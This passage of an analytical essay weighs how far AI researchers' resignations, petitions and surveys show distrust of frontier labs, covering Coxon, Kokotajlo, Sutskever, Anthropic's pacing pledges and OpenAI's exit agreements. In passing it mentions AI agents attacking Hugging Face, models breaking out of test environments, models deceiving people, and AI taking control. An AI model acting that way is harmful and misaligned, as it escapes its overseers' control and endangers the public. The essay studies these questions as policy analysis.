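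Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon's account of the danger and of the state of the science. Their support is remarkable because both are paid to work on this problem, both remained at the company, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. In the posts these outlets quoted, neither endorsed his verdict that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. People can accept that AI may kill everyone and that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and still disagree about whether a worried researcher should stay.

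Other replies were vaguer. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, joined Marks in calling the account "broadly accurate", according to paddo, who credits Fortune for the phrase. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution", which does not endorse any of Coxon's specific claims. Two OpenAI safety staff members, speaking for themselves, said that the companies should slow down. None of these replies supports the claim that many people at OpenAI had failed to grasp the stakes.

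### How good a witness is Coxon?

Critics quickly pointed out that he had worked at Anthropic only briefly, though they disagreed about how long. He told Mills that he had been there for four months. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, used the same figure against him ("all of four months"). Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, gave "about six weeks (or at most a few months)", linking to a post by the technology writer Ed Zitron. The Daily Caller, as cited by paddo, reported that he joined in July, which would mean he stayed between five and ten weeks.

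A July start is compatible with six weeks but not with four months, so at least one account is wrong. Coxon's own figure of four months is probably the most reliable, because he gave it directly and added a detail that Anthropic could contradict. He said he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, under a rule that staff must stay for six months. But that detail also comes from him, so it isn't independent support, and none of these accounts cites an employment record. On any of the figures, he spent less than half a year at Anthropic and most of the three years at OpenAI.

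That makes him a weak witness to how Anthropic usually behaves. It matters less for his claims about what people there believe, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed those. He had been at OpenAI long enough to know the company, but his criticism of it is about how deeply other people have absorbed something. That is hard to observe, and no colleague has confirmed it on the record.

Coxon worked in pretraining, so he would have had a good view of how fast models were improving. But alignment was not his field, so his opinion of how hard it is carries less weight than Hubinger's. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026). This suggests that Coxon had no special knowledge, and also that his fears were fairly ordinary among people doing the same work. He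 had come across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence, while still at school, so a sceptic could say that he had formed his conclusion before he worked in AI.

The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo thinks this shows an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message might arrange. That seems right, and preparing an announcement doesn't make it false. Critics also claimed that money from safety-advocacy fellowships was behind the publicity. Proof of payment would be a better reason for suspicion than an embargo. paddo considers the claims less well supported but notes that nobody had answered them.

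A more interesting objection is that warnings of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Coxon had anticipated this. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills, since he had left before his shares vested. That answers the objection for Anthropic, but he still owned equity in OpenAI and stood to gain if frightening people does raise the value of AI companies. However, he had just told 100 million people that OpenAI was gambling with their lives, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote its stock. Serazio's argument also does little to explain Hubinger's reply. Calling a product dangerously powerful might attract investors, but admitting that there is no plan for controlling it is much less likely to.

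Bode's larger complaint is that talk of software doomsday distracts from a worse problem, that American regulators no longer function. Bode offers this as a reason to ignore Coxon, but it supports Coxon's case, because if the regulators don't work, even more depends on how the companies choose to behave.

### What Amodei conceded

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered within days. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Both he and Coxon were worried about AI that improves AI and about the attack on Hugging Face.

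Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months. He had thought investing in risk prevention was enough, but now thought companies also had to slow the growth in capabilities so that prevention could keep up. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which companies must pursue "very carefully, if at all". He also said the Hugging Face attack was not OpenAI's problem alone, and that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

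Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei also admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", and used this to argue for letting outsiders in. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed the admission as support for an argument that the length of a company's reports doesn't show how complete they are.

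Amodei has argued for slowing down now, although he saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023. He says nobody could have used the time well then, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying their alignment risks, in his view, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

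Amodei and Coxon differ on the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be needed, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo sees them as also differing over who decides, because Coxon objected to a private company taking the gamble and Amodei responded by having Anthropic set its own pace while evaluators watched. That is true of the first step in Amodei's plan, the only one Anthropic committed to alone, but it leaves out the other two. In those, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits with government support, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

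In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) explains why he won't stop. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that a careful company can lower the risk for the whole industry. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He says it means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting the market spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

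Amodei admits that this strategy involves a tension. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but its lead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he adds.

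That last sentence would be a very strong promise if outsiders could tell when it applied, but the passage names no finding that would change Amodei's mind. His head of alignment science had said in September that there was no plan for superintelligence yet, and Amodei evidently did not regard that as enough to change it.

### The delay and the fourteen days

Anthropic made two commitments with the November essay without waiting for its rivals. In September it had promised to let evaluators in but had not promised to slow down alone. Now it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), relayed from TechCrunch. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that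 no particular incident prompted the delay; Amodei said it was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

This is real but modest restraint. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, so it now had public shareholders who might prefer the model sooner. Meanwhile, OpenAI had told reporters that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

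Anthropic's other commitment is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the new pledge. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 when the only sensible thing was to stop. After reading the pledge, he revised the 50 to 85. He calculated that it would give humanity 84 days if Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach the point where it could no longer stop its AI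 from taking control, and if each generation brought a full 14 days' delay. He considered both assumptions generous.

Six of the longer waits, at 60 to 90 days each, come to between 360 and 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By that measure, the law he proposes might provide about enough time, while the version he has adopted voluntarily would provide less than a quarter of that one-year minimum. Even these totals are too high, because human researchers and older models can keep improving capabilities during the waits.

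Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it, without waiting for competitors to do the same. He is among those who want the companies to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander had argued against that position in *Against SURA*, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin had defended it in reply.

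A defender of Anthropic could argue that it is unfair to judge the pledge as Amodei's whole plan, since he called the 14 days "a first small step" and an experiment. The rule also gives a company's safety researchers two weeks to use a new model before its capability researchers can. Häggström's total of 84 days doesn't include the six-week training delay, which would add 42 days if it happened only once and far more if Anthropic repeated it regularly. Most importantly, the defender could argue that if Anthropic stopped alone, the frontier would keep moving, and Anthropic would have less influence over how its rivals behaved or what laws governments passed.

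Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies to the point about influence by noting that Amodei himself says a company can lead the race to the top from second place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its position and keep some of its influence. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's idea of the "top" is still "woefully inadequate", so persuading other companies to copy it won't save anyone. He complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. He still agrees with much of the proposed legislation, including Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules should not shield companies from lawsuits.

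The defence is much better against the demand to stop than against the demand to wait longer. If Anthropic stopped, it might well lose its place in the industry. It would lose far less by waiting 60 days before using a new model for one kind of research, since under the pledge it could still sell the model and use it for everything else. Amodei thinks 60 days is about right for a law but has volunteered 14. That 46-day difference is a fairer measure of the company's restraint than its refusal to shut down.

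### Other departures that year

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, seven months before Coxon. In a public letter he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and from a whole series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself, at Anthropic and in society, how hard it was to let values govern actions. His complaint is closer to Campbell's gentle farewell than to Coxon's thread, because he described a pressure without accusing the company of giving in to it on any particular occasion. paddo lists it as the "same warning", which makes it sound more specific than it was.

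By paddo's count, Sharma's post reached about a million people, Leike's in 2024 about six million, and Coxon's 169 million within five days. Sharma and Leike had both led safety teams at the companies they left, so the best-placed witness did not get the most attention. It is plausible that Coxon's post spread because serving staff backed him up, as paddo argues, but Coxon also had an exclusive in a national newspaper.

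Coxon's thread did not mention Google, but researchers also left Google DeepMind in 2026, including Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels. Mills wrote that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety before Coxon did, but after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. If so, they gave up less money than he did and knew their employer better. A reader who discounts Coxon because he was new at Anthropic should give more weight to people with longer service, even though their departures drew less attention.

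Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind for a different kind of reason, a contract with the Pentagon. Objecting to military work doesn't depend on any forecast about AGI, and someone who shared all of Coxon's fears could still consider the contract proper. The remedies also differ. A six-week training delay or a 90-day wait would not address an objection to working for the military, and cancelling the contract would not change the race to superintelligence.

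## How much a resignation tells an outsider

Turner objected to a contract, and whether a contract exists is a question of fact. Most of the people who left over safety were asking outsiders to trust their judgement of a company's priorities, or of how its leaders would behave once they had AGI, which is harder to check. How much weight that judgement deserves depends partly on what they could see from inside the company and partly on who else was free to speak.

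### What insiders know and what they predict

Former employees can report some things first-hand. Leike knew how much computing power his team received, and Saunders knew which security controls he could have got around. Someone who sat in meetings with a chief executive can also compare what he said there with what he says in public, and outsiders have few other ways to tell when a leader is being less than candid.

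A senior post doesn't guarantee first-hand knowledge, though. In 2023 Sutskever, then also on OpenAI's board, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Two years later, lawyers questioned him about it under oath in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit roots. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had also repeated her account of why Altman left an earlier job, without asking the man she had heard it from.

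Part of the memo concerned the deployment safety board, which also featured in Kokotajlo's second-hand story about the test in India. A lawyer asked Sutskever whether Altman had supported or opposed sending the GPT-4 Turbo model to that board. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he answered, adding that he had thought he did at the time. He also had not expected his colleagues to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal, but more than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter demanding Altman's return.

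When several people repeat what Murati told them, an outsider has only one witness. Murati may have reported everything accurately, and the memo may still be true. Sutskever also said from his own experience that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

A former employee can only forecast how a company will behave once it has AGI. That forecast is better informed than an outsider's, because the former employee has watched the company's leaders make decisions when safety meant a small delay or expense. But a chief executive who rushes a product launch might become careful once the danger is obvious, or might rush more because there is more to gain.

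Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees by 2025, about five times as many as when the board fired Altman. Kokotajlo and Leike knew a much smaller company than the one that may build AGI.

### How OpenAI bought silence

Until May 2024, outsiders couldn't tell how many former employees had doubts about OpenAI, because the company had made it very expensive to express them. On 17 May the news site Vox described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, and Willison (2024) reproduces the central passage. The agreement forbade them to criticise the company "for the rest of their lives" or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many people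 was worth millions of dollars.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon afterwards, quotes the contract, which made signers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke their promises, with no upper limit. Its authors also read one clause as forbidding anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, argued that this clause only stopped people from taking OpenAI's business relationships, and the authors conceded that he might be right.

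Kokotajlo refused to sign. He believed he was giving up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. He could not say everything even then, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published leaked company papers, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents giving OpenAI this power over people's equity. Gizmodo took this to suggest that he did know. His signature doesn't prove that he read the documents, but it shows that he approved them, and a chief executive is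 responsible for what he signs.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Altman defended his honesty in general terms when he testified in Musk's case in May 2026, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

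OpenAI backed down the day after the leak. In a memo reported by NBC Los Angeles, it promised former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. The company said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and would release people from existing bans unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said.

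In practice, some people received an email saying only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. One former employee noticed that he could now criticise OpenAI but still could not mention that the agreement had existed, so he wrote to ask permission. The *Canaries* post estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released.

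Silence before May 2024 therefore says almost nothing about what former employees thought. Silence since then is not much easier to interpret. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to lead research at the evaluator METR, had signed the agreement but assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought other pressures mattered more:

- Confidentiality agreements forbid any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company.
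- Companies have informal power, such as collaborating less with a critic or making life harder for the critic's friends.
- Researchers often want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

OpenAI's reforms removed none of these, and whistleblower law mostly protects people who report crimes.

### What a sacrifice proves

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said. Economists call this a costly signal, an act too expensive for someone who is only pretending. OpenAI's later promise let him keep his equity after all, but this doesn't weaken the signal, because he refused when he expected to lose it.

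Kokotajlo's sacrifice is not evidence that he was right, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs, and he has revised his AGI forecast several times. The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it looks. A commenter on the *Canaries* post wished people realised "how useless it is to have money when the singularity happens" (the moment when AI transforms everything). Someone who expects that within three years loses less by giving up shares than someone planning for a long retirement. Others replied that people still have to live through the coming decades, or might want the money to fund safety research.

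If the commenter is right, giving up equity mainly shows that a person expects AGI soon. But Kokotajlo was refusing to promise not to criticise specifically OpenAI. Someone who expected AGI just as soon but trusted the company would have had little reason to turn the money down.

The sums have grown since then. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune. The company no longer threatens to take shares from its critics, but critics who own shares can still lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity was "this huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. Markov told Goldman that he stood to "lose a lot of money" if Musk's lawsuit succeeded.

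An accusation from a shareholder deserves some extra credence for this reason. But Markov had moved to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and people who change sides often have a low opinion of the place they left. An outsider can't easily tell which influence is stronger, so it is better to check whether documents support his specific allegation.

### Exit, voice and two polite departures

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave. From exit alone, managers can learn that someone is unhappy but not why. Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most, and who would have been the best critics, are often the first to go.

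A customer who leaves a restaurant can escape its bad food, but an employee who leaves a company that might build a catastrophic AI would still be exposed to the catastrophe. Hirschman saw that in such cases people may feel obliged to stay to prevent the worst, and may feel this more strongly as things deteriorate. So an employee who stays at Anthropic or OpenAI isn't necessarily content. Hubinger, for example, stayed while saying publicly that AI might kill everyone.

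Kokotajlo asked Altman to "pivot to safety", then left and pressed for change from outside. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, had a different aim when he left Google in May 2023. DW quotes him as saying he left so that he could discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied leaving to criticise the company and wrote that "Google has acted very responsibly". The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* quotes him as saying that his praise of Google would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore".

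That is sensible, and it applies to praise as much as to blame. Hinton's exit is evidence that a leading scientist thought AI was dangerous. It also counts mildly in favour of Google's conduct, at least up to 2023.

Sutskever's farewell a year later was even warmer. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes him calling the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and endorsing Altman by name. Yet he had spent at least a year thinking about how to remove Altman, and had told the directors that Altman lied. After the dismissal, he signed the letter demanding Altman's return. He later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

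He repeated the charge in court in May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. His stake in OpenAI was then worth about $7 billion, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony is better evidence than a polite goodbye because he gave it under oath and it could reduce the value of his stake. However, according to The Decoder, a law firm's investigation had cleared Altman after his return. Altman also told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board.

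Counting Sutskever's exit as a protest would also be wrong. Asked under oath why he left, he said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and he founded one, Safe Superintelligence. A person can have serious doubts and still leave for another reason, and Sutskever's farewell shows that parting words can leave those doubts out.

### Who leaves

Worried employees are more likely to resign than contented ones, so a list of people who left makes a company look more troubled than it is. Their departures also make the remaining staff look calmer each year, even if nobody has changed their mind.

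The Decoder's list of seven safety researchers who left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024 shows how mixed such a group can be. It includes Leike and Kokotajlo, who made public accusations against the company, but also Sutskever, who praised it, and two people OpenAI had dismissed over alleged leaks. Seven departures from safety teams are a reason to ask questions, but not all of them were protests.

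### What the number of exits can show

A small calculation shows how much a protest should change an outsider's mind. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, each with a 3% chance of leaving in public protest over some period if the company is unsafe and a 1% chance if it is safe. Before seeing anyone leave, an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the company is unsafe. These numbers are invented, and real companies are not simply safe or unsafe.

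| What the outsider sees | Chance of this if unsafe | Chance of this if safe | New probability that the company is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protest exits | 4.8% | 36.6% | 5% |
| At least one | 95.2% | 63.4% | 39% |
| Five or more | 18.2% | 0.3% | 96% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For at least one exit, the outsider multiplies 30% by 95.2% to get 28.6%, and 70% by 63.4% to get 44.4%. The first product is 39% of their sum.

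One exit raises the estimated probability that the company is unsafe only from 30% to 39%, because among 100 people somebody will probably leave in protest even if the company is safe. Five exits would be close to conclusive, but only if each person decided independently, which people who work together don't do.

Leike announced his resignation within hours of Sutskever's. Five of the seven people who made the main complaints about OpenAI in 2024 and early 2025 (Adler, Campbell, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Saunders) later joined Markov and others in a single brief in Musk's case, through the same lawyer. An unnamed insider described trust at OpenAI collapsing "like dominoes falling one by one", which might mean one person's doubts set off another's, or that a single person lost trust gradually. When the exit agreements ended, several people could speak at about the same time, which made 2024 look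 more like a sudden revolt than it may have been.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a bitter feud or widespread fear makes staff at a safe company as likely to quit as staff at an unsafe one. Five or more exits then raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that the company is unsafe to 67% instead of 96%. If four of the five people left only because the first did, the five exits are no stronger evidence than one, and the estimate returns to 39%.

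Contracts can also make an absence of protests less reassuring. In the table, an absence of protests lowers the estimate to 5%. If an exit agreement deters nine out of ten protests, whether or not the company is safe, the same absence lowers it only to 26%. OpenAI's quiet years before 2024 therefore offered very little reassurance.

### The objection that fear is contagious

Some critics think a wave of fear spread among AI researchers. Cantrill (2026) makes the case best in *The contagion of fear*. Cantrill, who builds computers for a living, begins with a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends told a room full of humanities students that a virus was spreading through their machines. The students panicked, and some still believed in the virus after the pranksters confessed. Cantrill thinks fear of extinction spreads among AI researchers in much the same way. He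 calls Coxon "more vector than index case", meaning that Coxon caught the fear from others and passed it on. Eventually, he argues, "the sheer number of frightened experts becomes its own kind of evidence", and people who disagree can't make themselves heard.

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, writes more bluntly that people who predict doom live in bubbles and that their audiences reward them for predicting more of it. He also notes that Hubinger used to work at MIRI, the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction. Hamiel's argument is weaker than Cantrill's because it explains why someone might exaggerate but doesn't show that anyone did.

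Hinton is an awkward case for both of them. He worked in AI for decades without sharing the fear, and 9to5Google quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He changed his mind in his seventies, as AI systems improved, so he didn't absorb the idea as a young recruit. But one late convert doesn't refute Cantrill, and people who became worried because Hinton was should not count as separate evidence.

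Confidence can also spread through an office, especially one where employees own so much stock. If a shared culture is a reason to discount employees who left, it is also a reason to discount those who stayed and say everything is under control.

Cantrill is right to discount the number of researchers who fear extinction, since ten of them may have gotten that fear from a single source. He is also right that training language models doesn't make anyone an expert on bioweapons or power grids. But his argument applies mainly to extinction, and he asks for stronger evidence the more extraordinary a claim is. The claims that a safety team was short of computing power and that a company threatened to take its former employees' equity are not extraordinary. OpenAI's own documents confirmed the equity threat.

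## How many insiders share the doubt

More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a short statement, in July 2026. This is the largest count of worried insiders so far. Amodei signed it. So did Coxon, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day. Six weeks later Coxon resigned from Amodei's company and wrote that it was not acting responsibly. Since both men signed the statement, a signature doesn't show that someone distrusts their employer.

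### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society might then need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow all frontier AI development. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown.

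The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). But The Decoder observed that the signatories "don't actually agree with each other", and some want something close to a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow down. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be urgent. A third OpenAI signatory, Vie McCoy, was "not in favor of stopping".

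Signing also carried little risk, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the statement. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its language. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign his exit agreement. Still, 267 of the statement's first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may not have wanted to appear in the news.

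The statement's line about competitive pressure bears most on trust. Everyone who signed accepted that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down by themselves, which is close to what Brundage and Adler said when they left OpenAI. This is a doubt about whether companies will show restraint, and it blames their situation rather than any particular leader. The statement doesn't show whether signers doubt their companies' candour, because they could sign without taking a view on whether their own company tells the truth.

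Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording was "softpedaling". He pointed out that "address emerging risks" could mean fixing models that break out of their test environments or stopping future AI from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was right because it let more people sign. The ambiguity is sensible for a petition, but people with many different beliefs could sign it, so it is a poor measure of what the signers believe.

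### What share of staff signed

The list had 1,134 names on the first day. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 1,300" in September, so the total had probably levelled off. On the first day, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was "conspicuously missing".

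Many of them were senior. Four Anthropic co-founders besides Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, also signed.

Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, roughly estimated the share of staff who signed by dividing the number of times each company's name appeared on the web page by the company's headcount on LinkedIn. The table's last column shows how many current employees had signed a much stronger statement the previous autumn, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

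| Company | Signed Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Signed the superintelligence statement, by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 6 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 5 |

That comes to about 4% of staff across the three companies. If every later signatory had also worked at one of them, the share would rise only to about 5%. Google's figure is the least reliable, because Trask counted signatories from anywhere in Google but divided by a headcount much smaller than the whole company's. Google's parent, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people in 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and the 199 Google signatories are 0.1% of that. The share among researchers is probably higher than any of these figures, since the headcounts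 include recruiters and salespeople.

The 96% who had not signed were not necessarily content. Trask counted on the first evening, when some staff may not have heard of the statement. Others may have agreed with Soares that it was too weak. Anthropic's employees also do not necessarily trust their leaders less than OpenAI's do, even though a higher share of them signed. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which makes signing easier, and the company attracts people who already worry about AI.

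The superintelligence statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Fifteen employees of these three companies signed, none of them corporate leaders. Some people will have changed their minds over the next nine months, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But most of the gap between 15 and 1,095 probably comes from how much each statement demanded and whether the employers approved.

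Some staff will sign letters that pressure their employers. In February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed one seeking limits on military uses of AI, some of them again anonymously. Staff may also sign in support of a company's leader, as they did in the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

### Kokotajlo's count of departures

People give up more by resigning than by adding a signature, so a count of those who left might be better evidence. In August 2024, Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety, but that within months only about 16 remained.

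Kokotajlo gave these figures in an interview, and Goldman's article contains no list of the 30 people or criteria for including them. It is unclear who should count, because Kokotajlo said some members of the disbanded superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. He had left in April, so he couldn't have seen the summer's departures from inside the company, although he still had friends there.

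He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", but added that he could not speak to everyone's reasons. But of the ten people Goldman names as having left, at least four (Jan Leike, John Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov) appear on the July 2026 list as employees of Anthropic or Thinking Machines, another AI company. These four may have given up on OpenAI or had a better offer, but they were still willing to work at companies that build advanced AI.

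The figure also lacks a baseline. Losing 47% would be unremarkable if OpenAI's other research teams had lost 40% of their people that year, but alarming if they had lost 10%. Most of the about 14 people who left made no public complaint, so their departures are weaker evidence than protests would be, but they support Leike's claim that safety researchers were having a hard time there.

OpenAI did not respond at first, but the next day a spokesperson sent Goldman much the same general statement it had given The New York Times in June. The company did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer others. Only OpenAI could have settled the matter, since it knows who worked on which team and when they left.

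### What researchers have told surveys

Surveys can reach people who would neither sign a petition nor resign. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey that invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. Of the 51 who responded (55.4%), 25 worked at such companies.

A majority of respondents supported 49 of the 50 practices, and 98% wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models before release. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had increased support, as it is easy to favour audits when no one has specified what the auditor may see.

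Company staff gave the 50 practices a higher average score than academics did, 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They were less supportive of some practices that would constrain a company. They gave 1.4 to pausing development when tests find dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 from everyone else, and 0.5 to notifying a government before deployment, compared with 1.5 from academics. With so few respondents, these gaps could easily be chance, and Schuett and colleagues found neither statistically significant. They also asked only what companies *should* do, so an employee who thought her company would never pause could still strongly agree that it should.

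Larger surveys have asked about the danger itself. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

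*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the same researchers' median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. It also warns that different wordings of the question produce substantially different dates.

One of the newest surveys appears to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%. Overall, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks.

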